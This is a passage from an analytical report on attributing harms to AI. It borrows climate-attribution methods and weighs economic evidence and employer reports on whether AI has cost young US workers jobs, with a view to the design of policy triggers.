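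World Weather Attribution (WWA) has done more than 100 rapid studies, and journals have since published 26 of them. WWA says the main findings have never changed in review. That is encouraging, but it is the group's own account, and a reviewer using the same data and method may not notice an error built into both. The 26 are not a random sample. Philip and colleagues recommend peer review when a study uses new methods or data, or when its result is likely to be controversial, since journals may not want routine studies. The reviewed studies may therefore include a disproportionate number of difficult ones, which would make the record somewhat more impressive.

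WWA does rapid studies only for kinds of events it already has experience analyzing in slower studies.

### From hot weather to deaths

Researchers at Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) estimated how many people the extra heat killed in 12 European cities during the heatwave of 23 June to 2 July 2025. They presented this estimate, which a probability ratio alone cannot provide, about a week after the heatwave ended.

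LSHTM's *First analysis to estimate number of heatwave deaths linked to climate change* (2025) describes how researchers used historical weather data to estimate that the ten days would have been 1 to 4°C cooler without warming. They already knew from earlier research how deaths varied with temperature in each city. Applying that relationship to the actual temperatures gave about 2,300 deaths, and applying it to the lower ones gave 800. The difference is 1,500 deaths, or 65% of the total. The Grantham Institute (2025), the Imperial centre that published the study, put 317 of these 1,500 deaths in Milan, 286 in Barcelona and 171 in London.

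Nobody had counted these deaths, because health officials often need about six months to publish mortality figures for a heatwave and doctors rarely record heat as a factor in a death. Pierre Masselot, one of the researchers, said the team could work this fast only because it had spent years developing the method and collecting data from the cities.

Later counts show how far off such estimates can be. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) also has a model that uses temperature to predict deaths. Its *Heat mortality monitoring report, England* (2026) put heat-associated deaths in the summer of 2025 at 1,504, about half of what the model had predicted. People may have adapted to heat since the years whose data such models use. *Summer heat deaths in 854 European cities more than tripled* (2025), which extended the Grantham Institute's earlier work, lists recent adaptation among the factors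 its calculation left out.

The following year went better. In July 2026 the Imperial and LSHTM researchers, working with the Met Office, estimated 2,736 heat deaths in England and Wales during that year's May and June heatwaves. About two weeks later, UKHSA's *Interim heat mortality monitoring report, England* (2026) gave 2,877 for England alone. One of the researchers called the figures "spectacularly close", according to Carbon Brief's *How heat-related deaths are counted by scientists and public health authorities* (2026). But for May, UKHSA's figure of 753 deaths was above the researchers' interval of 426 to 704, which had a central estimate of 553.

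Even a perfect match would have tested only the estimate of total deaths. The part due to climate change depends on how many people would have died in a cooler world, which no agency can count. The May and June estimates in Imperial College London's *Climate change increases heat health risks from 2026's May and June heatwaves* (2026) also show how someone designing a policy trigger could easily go wrong.

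| Heatwave | Estimated heat deaths | Due to climate change | Attributable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 553 | 327 | 59% |
| June 2026 | 2,183 | 825 | 38% |

The share was lower in June because heat that extreme would have killed many people even without warming. A trigger set at a 50% share would have fired in May but not in June, when climate change killed more than twice as many people. If the response is meant to help victims, the threshold should be a number of attributable deaths or job losses, not a percentage.

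### From all emissions to one company

Other researchers have tried to attribute damage to particular companies. In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, Callahan and Mankin (2025) link a company's emissions, including those from the fuel it sold, to extreme heat and then to economic losses. They estimate that emissions linked to Chevron very likely caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in heat-related losses from 1991 to 2020. They argue that science is no longer an obstacle to climate liability claims in court.

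Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors' Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* reported in May 2025 that only a small fraction of climate lawsuits worldwide had succeeded, and that none of those had led to liability damages. Some plaintiffs blame companies for specific events. Multnomah County in Oregon is suing Exxon Mobil and others over a deadly heat dome, and municipalities in Puerto Rico sued over the 2017 hurricanes, calling the defendants "more than a substantial cause". Vermont legislators received a draft of Callahan and Mankin's paper in February 2024 as evidence on a bill to recover climate costs from fossil fuel companies, and Maine legislators received the published version in May 2025.

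The top of the Chevron range is more than four times the bottom, so a judge who accepted the science would still have to choose a figure. Chevron could also argue that rivals would otherwise have sold much of the same oil, just as an AI developer can point to competing models. But a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it, so tonnes at least offer a common unit for dividing the damage. AI companies have no such unit, because a million tokens of advice to a hacker can do far more harm than a million tokens of customer-service chat, even if both cost the same to produce.

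### The storyline alternative

Some climate scientists prefer the storyline approach, in which they take the weather pattern as given, for example a high-pressure system that sat over a city for a week, and ask how much worse warming made the result. This helps explain why a disaster was so severe. But it does not show how much more often such disasters now happen, so it yields no probability ratio or attributable share.

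Van Oldenborgh and colleagues worry that, when a study fixes the weather in detail, an analyst who simulates a cooler climate and finds a milder event could mistake the difference for the effect of warming. The conditions on the day were close to ideal for producing the extreme, so almost any change to them may weaken it. Philip and colleagues suggest simulating a warmer climate as well, because the analyst can detect the mistake if the event weakens in both simulations. They also find storylines hard to standardise, since each one takes fresh research judgement. They don't regard the approach as wrong, and they cite Lloyd and Oreskes's view that the choice of approach should depend on the question.

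For some harms from AI, investigators may only be able to produce a storyline. An engineered epidemic might happen only once, leaving no similar events from which to calculate a rate. Investigators could still take the attackers, their training and their equipment as given and work out what the AI system added. That might be enough to justify withdrawing a model, but it wouldn't help in applying a trigger that depends on how much AI has increased the frequency of attacks.

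### What carries over to AI

Governments could copy World Weather Attribution's working arrangements now. A standing team could meet every week, choose cases by published criteria, apply a method that reviewers approved before the case arose, and give an uncertainty interval with every estimate. The team could also be allowed to answer "cannot tell".

The simulations are harder to copy. Climate models rest on physical laws that hold with or without human emissions, and scientists can test the models against a century of weather. No tested model simulates an economy without AI. Economic models describe how firms and households behave, and this behaviour changes when technology does. Businesses have also used generative AI for only a few years, while WWA wants at least 50 years of records before it fits a trend. War is even harder to model, because commanders without AI might have chosen different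 targets or fought a different campaign, and there is no long series of similar wars from which to estimate a trend.

Warming is also unusually easy to study as a cause. It can be summarized in one number, global average temperature, and a heatwave in Paris does not cause the emissions that made it hotter. AI use has no agreed single measure, and firms already in trouble may be the quickest to adopt it, which would make it hard to tell whether AI caused their problems.

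The heat-death studies needed an estimate of the temperature without warming and a curve relating temperature to deaths. For AI, the equivalent of the first is easy, at least for a world with no AI at all, because everyone's direct exposure would be zero. But the curve is missing, because nobody has decades of data on how many jobs disappear at each level of AI use. The curve may also change over time. After the 2003 heatwave, Paris and Barcelona introduced heat plans, and excess deaths from high temperatures there more than halved. Philip and colleagues give this as a reason to attribute the weather rather than the damage. A jobs trigger has to attribute the damage, because that is what it is supposed to measure.

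WWA's practice of testing models before using them could still be useful. Reviewers could run a proposed method on the 2009 recession, which happened long before ChatGPT. If the method attributed many of the job losses in that recession to generative AI, they should reject it. Passing would show that the method can tell an ordinary recession from an AI shock, but not that it would measure a real AI shock correctly. If the government also adopted the rule that at least two models must pass, the team might often have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. The legislature would need to decide beforehand whether people who lost their jobs would get the money in that case.

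## How much job loss can economists attribute to AI?

No tested model can simulate an economy without AI, so economists mostly compare exposed workers, whose work AI could largely do, with workers whose work it can do very little of. Among Americans in their early twenties, employment in these two groups has diverged widely since late 2022. Economists disagree about how much of the gap AI caused, and their estimates of the loss range from roughly zero to almost a fifth of exposed young workers' jobs.

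### Scoring exposure

Economists give each occupation a score for AI exposure. In *AI and Labor Market Trends*, the Stanford economist Chandar (2026) explains that this requires knowing which tasks a job involves and how well AI can do them. The US Department of Labor's O*NET database lists the tasks. Eloundou and colleagues published the most widely used scores in 2024. They used GPT-4 to assess whether a language model could greatly reduce the time each task takes, and human raters checked the results. An occupation's score reflects the share of its tasks that meet this standard. Chandar lists mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders among the most exposed occupations. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) calculate that average scores for broad groups of occupations range from 0.07 in construction to 0.74 in computing and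 mathematics.

Economists then rank the occupations by exposure and split them into fifths, which have equal numbers of occupations but different numbers of workers. In the payroll sample behind the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, the most exposed fifth held 38.3% of jobs in November 2022 and the least exposed held 6.4%.

These scores measure what AI could do, which may differ from what people use it for. Anthropic's Economic Index measures use by matching millions of conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks. It also separates conversations where people hand a task over (automation) from those where they work on it with the model. The two kinds of measure often give different results. Brookings notes that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on current use.

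A fixed score also becomes outdated when employers change the job. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to extract tasks from 9.4 million American job advertisements. The average exposure of advertised work fell during 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onwards, about 52% of the decline came from employers advertising fewer exposed jobs, 39% from employers rewriting the tasks within jobs, and the rest from the two combined. If a company gives its routine customer queries to a chatbot and keeps its staff for the difficult ones, a study with fixed scores still counts those staff as highly exposed and records no change.

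### The "Canaries" study

The best-known estimate comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which first appeared in August 2025. It uses records from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. The main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. The records arrive quickly, include age and job title, and are large enough to follow 22-to-25-year-olds in particular occupations, which official household surveys are not.

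The basic method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in employment in the exposed group and subtracts the change in a comparison group. The latest figures for workers aged 22 to 25 are as follows, with November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, set at 100.

| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 100 | 89 | −11 |
| Three less exposed fifths | 100 | 110 | +10 |

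The difference is 21 points. If employment in exposed jobs had kept pace with the others, it would be at 110, so it is 21/110, or 19%, below that level. This measures AI's effect only if the two groups would have grown equally without AI, which nobody can observe. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use older workers as a partial check. In the same exposed occupations, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%, so whatever held back young workers' employment did not have the same effect on older workers.

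An event study repeats the subtraction for every month, always relative to the same starting month, and plots the results. If the line is flat before the starting month and bends afterwards, the assumption of equal growth looks more plausible. Here the line isn't flat, because young workers in the most exposed fifth gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed fifth during the pandemic, when office staff could work from home. They had lost that advantage by November 2022 and have since fallen about 17 points below where they stood in 2018–19.

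Firm-time fixed effects deal with a different problem, which is that firms with many exposed jobs may shrink for reasons unrelated to AI. In an invented example, a software company and a supermarket chain each employ 100 people in their early twenties. The software company has 90 in exposed jobs and 10 in other jobs, and the supermarket chain has the reverse. Higher interest rates lead the software company to cut both kinds of job by 20%, while the supermarket chain expands both by 10%. Across the two firms, exposed jobs fall from 100 to 83 and other jobs rise from 100 to 107, a 24-point gap that AI did not cause. Firm-time fixed effects remove this gap because they adjust for each firm's overall change in each month, leaving only differences between jobs inside the same firm, which are zero in this example.

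The adjustment can also remove job losses that AI caused. If the software company had cut every type of job by 20% because a rival with better AI took its customers, the method would exclude those losses.

With this adjustment, the first version of the study reported a 13% relative decline for the most exposed young workers, using data to July 2025. The figure reached about 16% by October 2025. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, February 2026) reported that the adjusted decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that something other than AI probably explains at least part of the earlier losses.

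The August 2026 revision leads with the simple gap instead, and describes it as a fact about employment rather than an estimate of what AI caused. The shortfall has grown on this measure, but the adjusted estimate has shrunk, mostly because the authors improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in titles for many of the roughly 30% of records that lacked one.

| Data to | Simple gap | Gap after removing firm-wide changes |
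|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 15% | 13% |
| October 2025 | not reported | about 16% |
| June 2026 | 19% | about 5% to 7% |

The 5% estimate uses the original rules about which firms to include. If the true effect were zero, chance would still produce an estimate at least that far from zero about a quarter of the time. The 7% estimate uses looser rules and is statistically significant. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that this raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused.

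In the adjusted figures, young workers in the second most exposed fifth show a larger decline, of about 11%, than those in the most exposed fifth. If AI were the only cause and the exposure scores were accurate, the most exposed fifth should show the larger decline. The results also depend on how the authors treat missing job titles. By June 2026, employment of the most exposed young workers was 12% below its 2022 level when the authors filled the gaps with their preferred method, and 8% below when they left out workers with missing titles.

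The best evidence that AI plays some part in job losses is how the losses vary across occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations by how people in them use Claude. Young workers' employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation of use for automation. It showed no such decline in occupations where people mostly use Claude as a collaborator, and employment of workers over 40 in those occupations rose slightly. We would not expect this pattern if interest rates had caused the losses.

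### Interest rates and timing

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, think the rate increases explain most of the pattern. They examined 238 million job advertisements and found that vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year.

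They also doubt that companies could have acted so fast. Nearly half of the employment decline among young software engineers and customer-service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI first let businesses build ChatGPT into their own systems in March of that year, and did not release a version with security assurances for companies until August. A large employer would have had to decide that an error-prone chatbot could replace junior staff, and reorganise around it, within about six months.

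They point out that a general hiring freeze can reduce the number of young workers even if employers aren't singling them out. If a profession has equal numbers of people at every age from 22 to 65 and stops hiring for a year without laying anyone off, the 22-to-25 group shrinks by 25%, because the 25-year-olds move out of it and no new 22-year-olds join. Every other age group stays the same size because younger colleagues move up into it. Since hiring slowed most in AI-exposed occupations, this effect would be largest there. Advertisements for junior and senior posts in those occupations fell roughly in parallel, which is consistent with a general slowdown in hiring.

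Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs has fallen by more than this arithmetic can explain. They find a similar gap in jobs that need no degree, where people start younger and the number of young workers depends less on each year's intake of graduates.

Both sides of the debate over interest rates cite a 2020 paper by Zens, Böck and Zörner. Iscenko and Curto Millet take it to show that rate rises hit easily automated work hardest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use its estimates to score occupations by their sensitivity to interest rates, and find that AI-exposed ones are less sensitive on average, since the most sensitive include construction. Adjusting for this sensitivity barely changes the gap between the most and least exposed young workers, from 17.9 points to 17.8. But they concede that the scores predate 2020 and mostly reflect industries that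 make goods, so the scores may be a poor guide to how the 2022 increases affected software and finance.

Their better reply is that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked and begun to fall. If the gap reflected only the end of the pandemic boom, it should have stopped growing in late 2022, when exposed jobs returned to their old relative position.

In the October 2026 version of their study, Frank and colleagues test the timing with different data, using monthly unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in each broad occupational group is claiming benefits. For exposed groups, this risk began to rise in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT appeared. When they ignore interest rates, they estimate a large effect of AI exposure after the launch. The effect is no longer significant once they let exposed occupations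 respond differently to interest rates.

This is a serious challenge to treating ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as the start of an experiment, but it is weaker evidence that AI has had no effect since. Interest rates rose over much the same period in which AI spread, so their effects are hard to separate. Benefit claims also mostly miss first-time job seekers, who seldom qualify. Frank and colleagues recognise this and turn to 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. They find that graduates from 2021 onwards entered jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier classes, and that this gap also opened before ChatGPT. But the LinkedIn records stop in December 2024, and the adjusted decline in the ADP data became significant only that year.

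Frank and colleagues cite an experiment that showed employers evidence of what AI can do. The employers raised their estimates of how much work it could automate but did not change their hiring plans. This is some evidence against the idea that employers cut hiring early because they expected AI to improve.

### Education, remote work and the choice of data

Besides responding differently to interest rates, exposed occupations have a much larger share of workers with degrees. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap for the most exposed young workers falls from 18 points to 9, and in their larger sample from 19 to 6. The smaller number is closer to AI's effect if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared. But a degree mostly certifies written knowledge, which language models reproduce well, so adjusting for education may remove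 part of AI's effect, in which case the larger number is the better guide. Economists can't tell which is right from the payroll records alone.

Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements and found that employers had shifted away from junior hires in AI-exposed jobs, but that the link with AI disappeared once they accounted for how easily people could do the work from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the calculation as closely as they could with ADP's records, and found that the link with AI remained while the link with remote work shrank. A government that specified the statistical method in law but not the data source could therefore still get opposite answers.

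The ADP sample also contains few firms with under ten employees and excludes any firm founded after the sample begins, so it can't show whether graduates who would once have joined a large company now join a new one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked the sample against the Census Bureau's American Community Survey for 2022 to 2024. In the payroll data, young workers in the most exposed occupations fell 13 points behind those in the least exposed. In the survey they fell 2 points behind, which is too little to distinguish from zero. The results are close for professional services, information and finance, where both sources show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The payroll gap may therefore be reasonably accurate for office industries but not for the whole country.

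### Comparing firms instead of occupations

Economists can also check whether firms that use AI cut junior jobs more than firms that don't. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same pattern by age as in the United States, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). But the changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet add that the effects on Danish workers' hours and earnings were precisely estimated at zero, which is more informative than an estimate too imprecise to rule anything out.

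This is probably the best reason to doubt that falling youth employment in exposed jobs is by itself a sign of AI's effect, but it isn't conclusive. Staff at firms that don't encourage chatbot use may use chatbots anyway, which would make the two groups of firms more alike than they appear. Firms without AI may also be losing business to firms with it.

American studies of firms have reached different results. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger find that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, compared with those that did not. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites another study in which total employment grew by 10% in the two years after firms bought AI. Both results can be true, since a firm may grow while hiring fewer beginners. But firms choose when to adopt AI, and those already planning to expand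 may adopt it first.

### Jobs that nobody was hired for

The decline in the ADP data comes from reduced hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that separations (departures from a firm for any reason) have become less common since 2022 in both exposed and less exposed jobs. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in others.

Suppose a company has 100 junior analysts. Each year 30 of them leave or are promoted, and it hires 30 more. With AI doing some of the work, it hires only 15. After a year it has 85 analysts and has laid off nobody. A count of AI-related layoffs would record zero, even if every employer reported its reasons honestly. The bipartisan bill in Congress to track layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor would therefore miss most of the effect that economists have the best evidence for.

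Compensation would be difficult too. A worker who loses a job can show a dismissal letter, but the 15 people the company would have hired don't know that it would have hired them. Some went to other firms and some are still looking. A new graduate with no work history usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so extending benefits, as Senate Democrats propose, would do little for the group that appears worst affected. Support for everyone in their early twenties who is looking for work would reach that group without anyone having to identify the 15.

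Layoffs may follow later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

### A gap between groups is not a total

Difference-in-differences measures how much worse one group did than another, so it can't detect an effect that both groups share. If AI eliminated a tenth of the jobs in every occupation, employment in exposed and less exposed occupations would fall by the same proportion, and the estimated effect would be zero.

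Comparing exposed jobs with other jobs can also show a large effect when no jobs have been lost. For example, 100 young people might work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. If AI leads 10 of the first group to become electricians or nurses instead, exposed employment falls to 90 and other employment rises to 110. The gap is 20 percentage points, although the same 200 people are working. Some of the 10% growth in less exposed jobs in the ADP data may have happened this way.

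Firm-time fixed effects widen the range of job losses that an estimate can miss, because they remove anything that affects a whole firm as well as anything that affects the whole economy.

SIEPR compares unemployment rates rather than employment. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points among those in the least exposed fifth. SIEPR concludes that the whole labour market has softened and that AI's effect on total employment is probably small. This is the most natural reading, since it would be odd for AI to raise unemployment most among cleaners and builders. But the comparison rules out only a large extra effect on exposed workers. If office staff who lost jobs to AI took jobs that would otherwise have gone to builders and cleaners, unemployment could rise in both groups. Neither group includes people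 who have never worked, because they have no previous occupation. SIEPR reports separately that unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years.

The newest monthly data, from the dashboard's October 2026 update, show that the results depend heavily on the comparison group. Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 changed over the previous year as follows.

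| | Most exposed fifth | Least exposed fifth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | −5.4% | −3.6% | 1.8 points |
| Men | −3.1% | +1.1% | 4.2 points |

In jobs exposed to AI, employment fell more for young women than for young men. But women's employment also fell in the least exposed jobs, so the gap between the most and least exposed jobs is less than half as large for women. Men's losses would therefore look more clearly due to AI under a policy trigger based on that gap, while women would come first if the trigger were the fall in exposed jobs alone. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says the dashboard measures correlation, not causation, so neither trigger would satisfy a requirement that AI caused the losses.

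Monthly figures can also change quickly. *Canaries Dashboard*, Richardson's series of posts for ADP, reported that employment of young workers in highly exposed jobs was 4.3% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier, and 3% lower in July. July was the 34th month of decline in a row, so the direction is not in doubt, but a trigger set at a 4% fall would have fired in June and switched off in July.

### How many jobs is that?

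In November 2022, about 74 of every 1,000 workers in the payroll sample, or 7.4%, were aged 22 to 25. If a fifth of those 74 worked in the most exposed jobs and their employment fell by 16%, the loss would be about 2.4 jobs per 1,000, or 0.24% of all employment.

That sum understates the number exposed because the most exposed occupations are also large. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that 57% of young workers, or about 42 of the 74, were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. How much job loss can be attributed to AI then depends on what would have happened to these workers without it.

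| Assumption | Missing jobs per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|
| A fifth of young workers are exposed, and AI cut their jobs by 16% | 2.4 |
| 57% are exposed, and their jobs would have grown as fast as other young workers' jobs | 8.9 |
| 57% are exposed, and AI caused only the decline that remains after removing firm-wide changes | 3.4 |
| Total employment of young workers would have stayed level | 1.4 |

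The third row combines the adjusted declines of about 7% and 11% in the two exposed fifths, which average about 8%. The last row uses the 1.9% fall in young workers' total employment, so it accounts for those who moved into less exposed work. None of the rows is a lower limit, because AI's share could be even smaller, or zero, if higher interest rates would have reduced youth employment without AI.

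Even the highest figure is less than 1% of employment. If all those people were unemployed and looking for work, they would raise an unemployment rate of 4% to just under 5%, far below the 8.5% in the Senate bill. A national trigger can therefore fail to activate while one age group loses a large part of its opportunities. A trigger for 22-to-25-year-olds would be more sensitive to such losses, but it would depend on narrower data and on the disputed comparisons above. These figures also can't simply be scaled up to the whole country, because the payroll sample contains too many exposed occupations and too few small firms.

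### From first signal to partial agreement

In 2024, ADP Research found that the United States had employed fewer software developers that January than six years earlier. The wider debate began with the first version of the "Canaries" study in August 2025. Iscenko and Curto Millet replied in January 2026, and in February Brynjolfsson and colleagues accepted that AI was probably not the whole reason for the losses before 2024. By the summer, SIEPR was writing that the poor market for graduates "may be partly due to AI", and that a direct effect from AI was more plausible from 2024 onward than in 2022.

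It therefore took about a year to get from the first prominent estimate to partial agreement, or about two years from ADP's early warning. The two sides agree that the gap exists, that AI is a weak explanation for it in 2022 and 2023, and that there have been no mass job losses so far. They don't agree on how much job loss to attribute to AI, and Frank and colleagues were still arguing in October 2026 that AI may not be the root cause at all. A trigger that required even this much agreement would have come too late for many of the people it was meant to help. Someone who lost a job when the study first came out and drew the standard 26 weeks of unemployment benefit would have received the last payment in about February 2026, while the two sides were still debating interest rates.

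## Can employers be relied on to say when AI caused a layoff?

Economists have argued for more than a year about how many jobs young Americans have lost to AI. Asking employers should be quicker, since they decide whom to lay off and presumably know why, but their answers vary widely depending on where they give them. In public announcements, they blamed AI for 142,393 US job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026. On the layoff form that New York State requires, only one employer had blamed automation by late May, for 46 jobs.

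### A count of announcements

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies hire to help laid-off staff find new work, publishes a monthly tally of the job cuts that US employers announce. It sorts the cuts by the reason the employer gave and has counted AI separately since 2023. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the tally does not independently measure what drove each cut.

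*Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counts 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, up from 43,994 in October. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of them, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. That is 28% of November's cuts and more than 16 times the number blamed on AI in October. Companies blamed market and economic conditions for another third, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

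The AI count varies widely from month to month. It was 112,713 at the end of July, and August, September and October together added only about 8,700. In 2025 it rose from 54,694 at the end of November to 54,836 at the end of December, an increase of just 142 cuts.

One large company can account for much of an industry's announced job cuts in a month. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and Procter & Gamble's plan probably accounts for many of them.

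If Congress had promised extra income support whenever employers blamed AI for 10,000 cuts in a month, the trigger would have behaved as follows.

| | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts blamed on AI | about 1,300 | 20,992 |
| Share of all announced cuts | about 3% | 28% |
| Does the trigger fire? | No | Yes |
| Unemployment rate | 4.1% | 4.0% |

*US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that employers shed 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, but that unemployment fell. The extra support would have started before most of Procter & Gamble's cuts had happened, and it could have ended in December. Officials could use the monthly count as an early signal to prepare, but it is a poor trigger for payments because they would go out when companies announce planned cuts, not when people lose their jobs.

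Averaging over three months would smooth the count. The trigger would then not have fired in November, because the average for September to November was below 10,000 even if none of the 8,700 came from August. It would have fired at least once before August, since the count averaged about 16,000 a month from January to July.

A trigger based on AI's share of all announced job cuts would have a different fault, because a drop in other layoffs, such as those in government, could set it off. Between the first 11 months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, AI's share rose more than fourfold, from 4.7% to 20.6%, while the number of cuts blamed on AI rose only by a factor of 2.6. The share grew faster because total cuts fell by 41%, partly due to a 92% drop in government cuts.

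### A count of official notices

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs, and New York has a stricter version. Since March 2025, New York's form has included a checkbox for employers to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks the box must name the technology, such as AI or robotics.

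By the end of January 2026, New York had received more than 750 layoff notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, and none gave AI as a reason, according to GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. The state's labour department later told the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor that, as of late May, only the coffee company Nespresso had ticked the box (*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, 2026). Nespresso was laying off 46 people, equal to about 0.2% of the workers covered by the notices received through January.

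Even this tiny count is unclear. Nespresso filed its notice on 13 January, before the state reported that nobody had cited AI. *Premium Coffee Machine Maker Nespresso to Lay Off 46* (Singla, 2026) reported that the company gave no reason for the layoffs. The state may have overlooked the tick, or Nespresso may have added it later. In December, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) still put the number of notices citing AI at zero.

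The form covers fewer job losses than Challenger's tally does. A mass layoff requires a notice only if it affects at least 250 full-time workers within 30 days, or at least 25 who make up a third of the site's staff (Gutstein and Uddin, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, 2025). An employer could dismiss 249 people from an office of 1,000 in a month without filing. A nurses' union says that a Bronx hospital replaced 12 nurses with AI (TechSpot, *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*, 2026), and a layoff that small would not require a notice either. Nor would a company have to file if it cut jobs by not replacing people who leave.

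These limits probably don't explain the whole gap. In the first 11 months of 2025, employers nationally blamed AI for just under 5% of announced cuts. At that rate, New York employers would have blamed AI for laying off about 1,300 of the 28,300 workers. New York's rate may well have been lower than that of West Coast technology companies, but even a tenth of the national rate would give 130 workers.

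The wording of the form may also discourage employers from ticking the box. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) notes that the state changed its form without changing the statute, so employers may wonder whether they have to answer, though Gutstein and Uddin call the checkbox mandatory. Employers may also be unsure what counts as automation, or whether to tick the box when AI was one reason among several. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that the checkbox will achieve little without clear guidance.

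### Why companies overstate or understate AI's role

Companies announce layoffs partly for investors, who may be pleased to hear that the same work can be done with fewer people. A New York layoff notice goes to the workers, their union and local politicians, and an employer gains nothing by telling them that AI is replacing workers. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) identified employers' reluctance as an obstacle before the checkbox was in use.

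The delivery company UPS gave conflicting accounts of AI's role in its layoffs in early 2024. Its chief executive, Carol Tomé, said that new technologies including AI had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's 116-year history. According to Fortune's *How many workers laid off because of AI* (2024), a spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers and that executives had drawn no explicit connection between AI and the layoffs.

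Narayanan and Kapoor think companies mostly overstate AI's role, which is called "AI washing". When the payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs in February 2026, its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI made smaller teams possible. But Block had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. A data scientist who left the company said she had seen "very limited gains in productivity" from AI. Snap, which owns Snapchat, also cited AI when it cut about 1,000 jobs in April, after an activist investor had demanded savings. About 150 of those jobs were in its augmented reality division and covered many roles, whereas cuts due to AI would more likely have fallen on programmers across the company.

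These details show that both companies had other reasons to cut jobs, but they don't rule out AI as a cause. A company short of money may lay off more people, or different people, because AI can do some of their work. In that case, the layoffs may depend on both causes, and neither the company's explanation nor its critics' would be complete.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 59% of US hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it is better received than admitting to financial constraints. AI may still have been a real reason for some of those decisions. In a separate survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% said they had made large cuts "in anticipation of" AI, while only 2% said they had made large cuts because of AI they were already using.

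Narayanan and Kapoor count these anticipatory cuts as evidence that executives have believed a misleading story. They may be right, but the cuts still pass the but-for test if the executives would have kept the staff had AI not existed. Someone dismissed in favor of software that never works needs income support as much as someone the software replaced. A levy on AI developers is harder to justify in these cases, since a developer could fairly object to paying for a customer's bad guess.

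Other companies have had little to gain from what they said about AI and layoffs. When the software company Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, the press linked the cuts to its new deals with AI developers, but its chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI". Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026* quotes Oracle's annual report as stating that the company's use of AI had led to reductions in its workforce. False statements in an annual report carry legal risk, but investors also read these reports, so even this statement isn't an admission against the company's interest.

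Employers get no publicity from answering a survey and don't risk much blame. When the New York Fed surveyed businesses in New York and northern New Jersey, very few reported laying anyone off because of AI, although some had scaled back hiring. This suggests that concealment isn't the only reason New York's count is close to zero. But the survey counted firms, not jobs, so its results could be much the same if a few very large employers had made most of the cuts.

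### What "substantially due to" would mean

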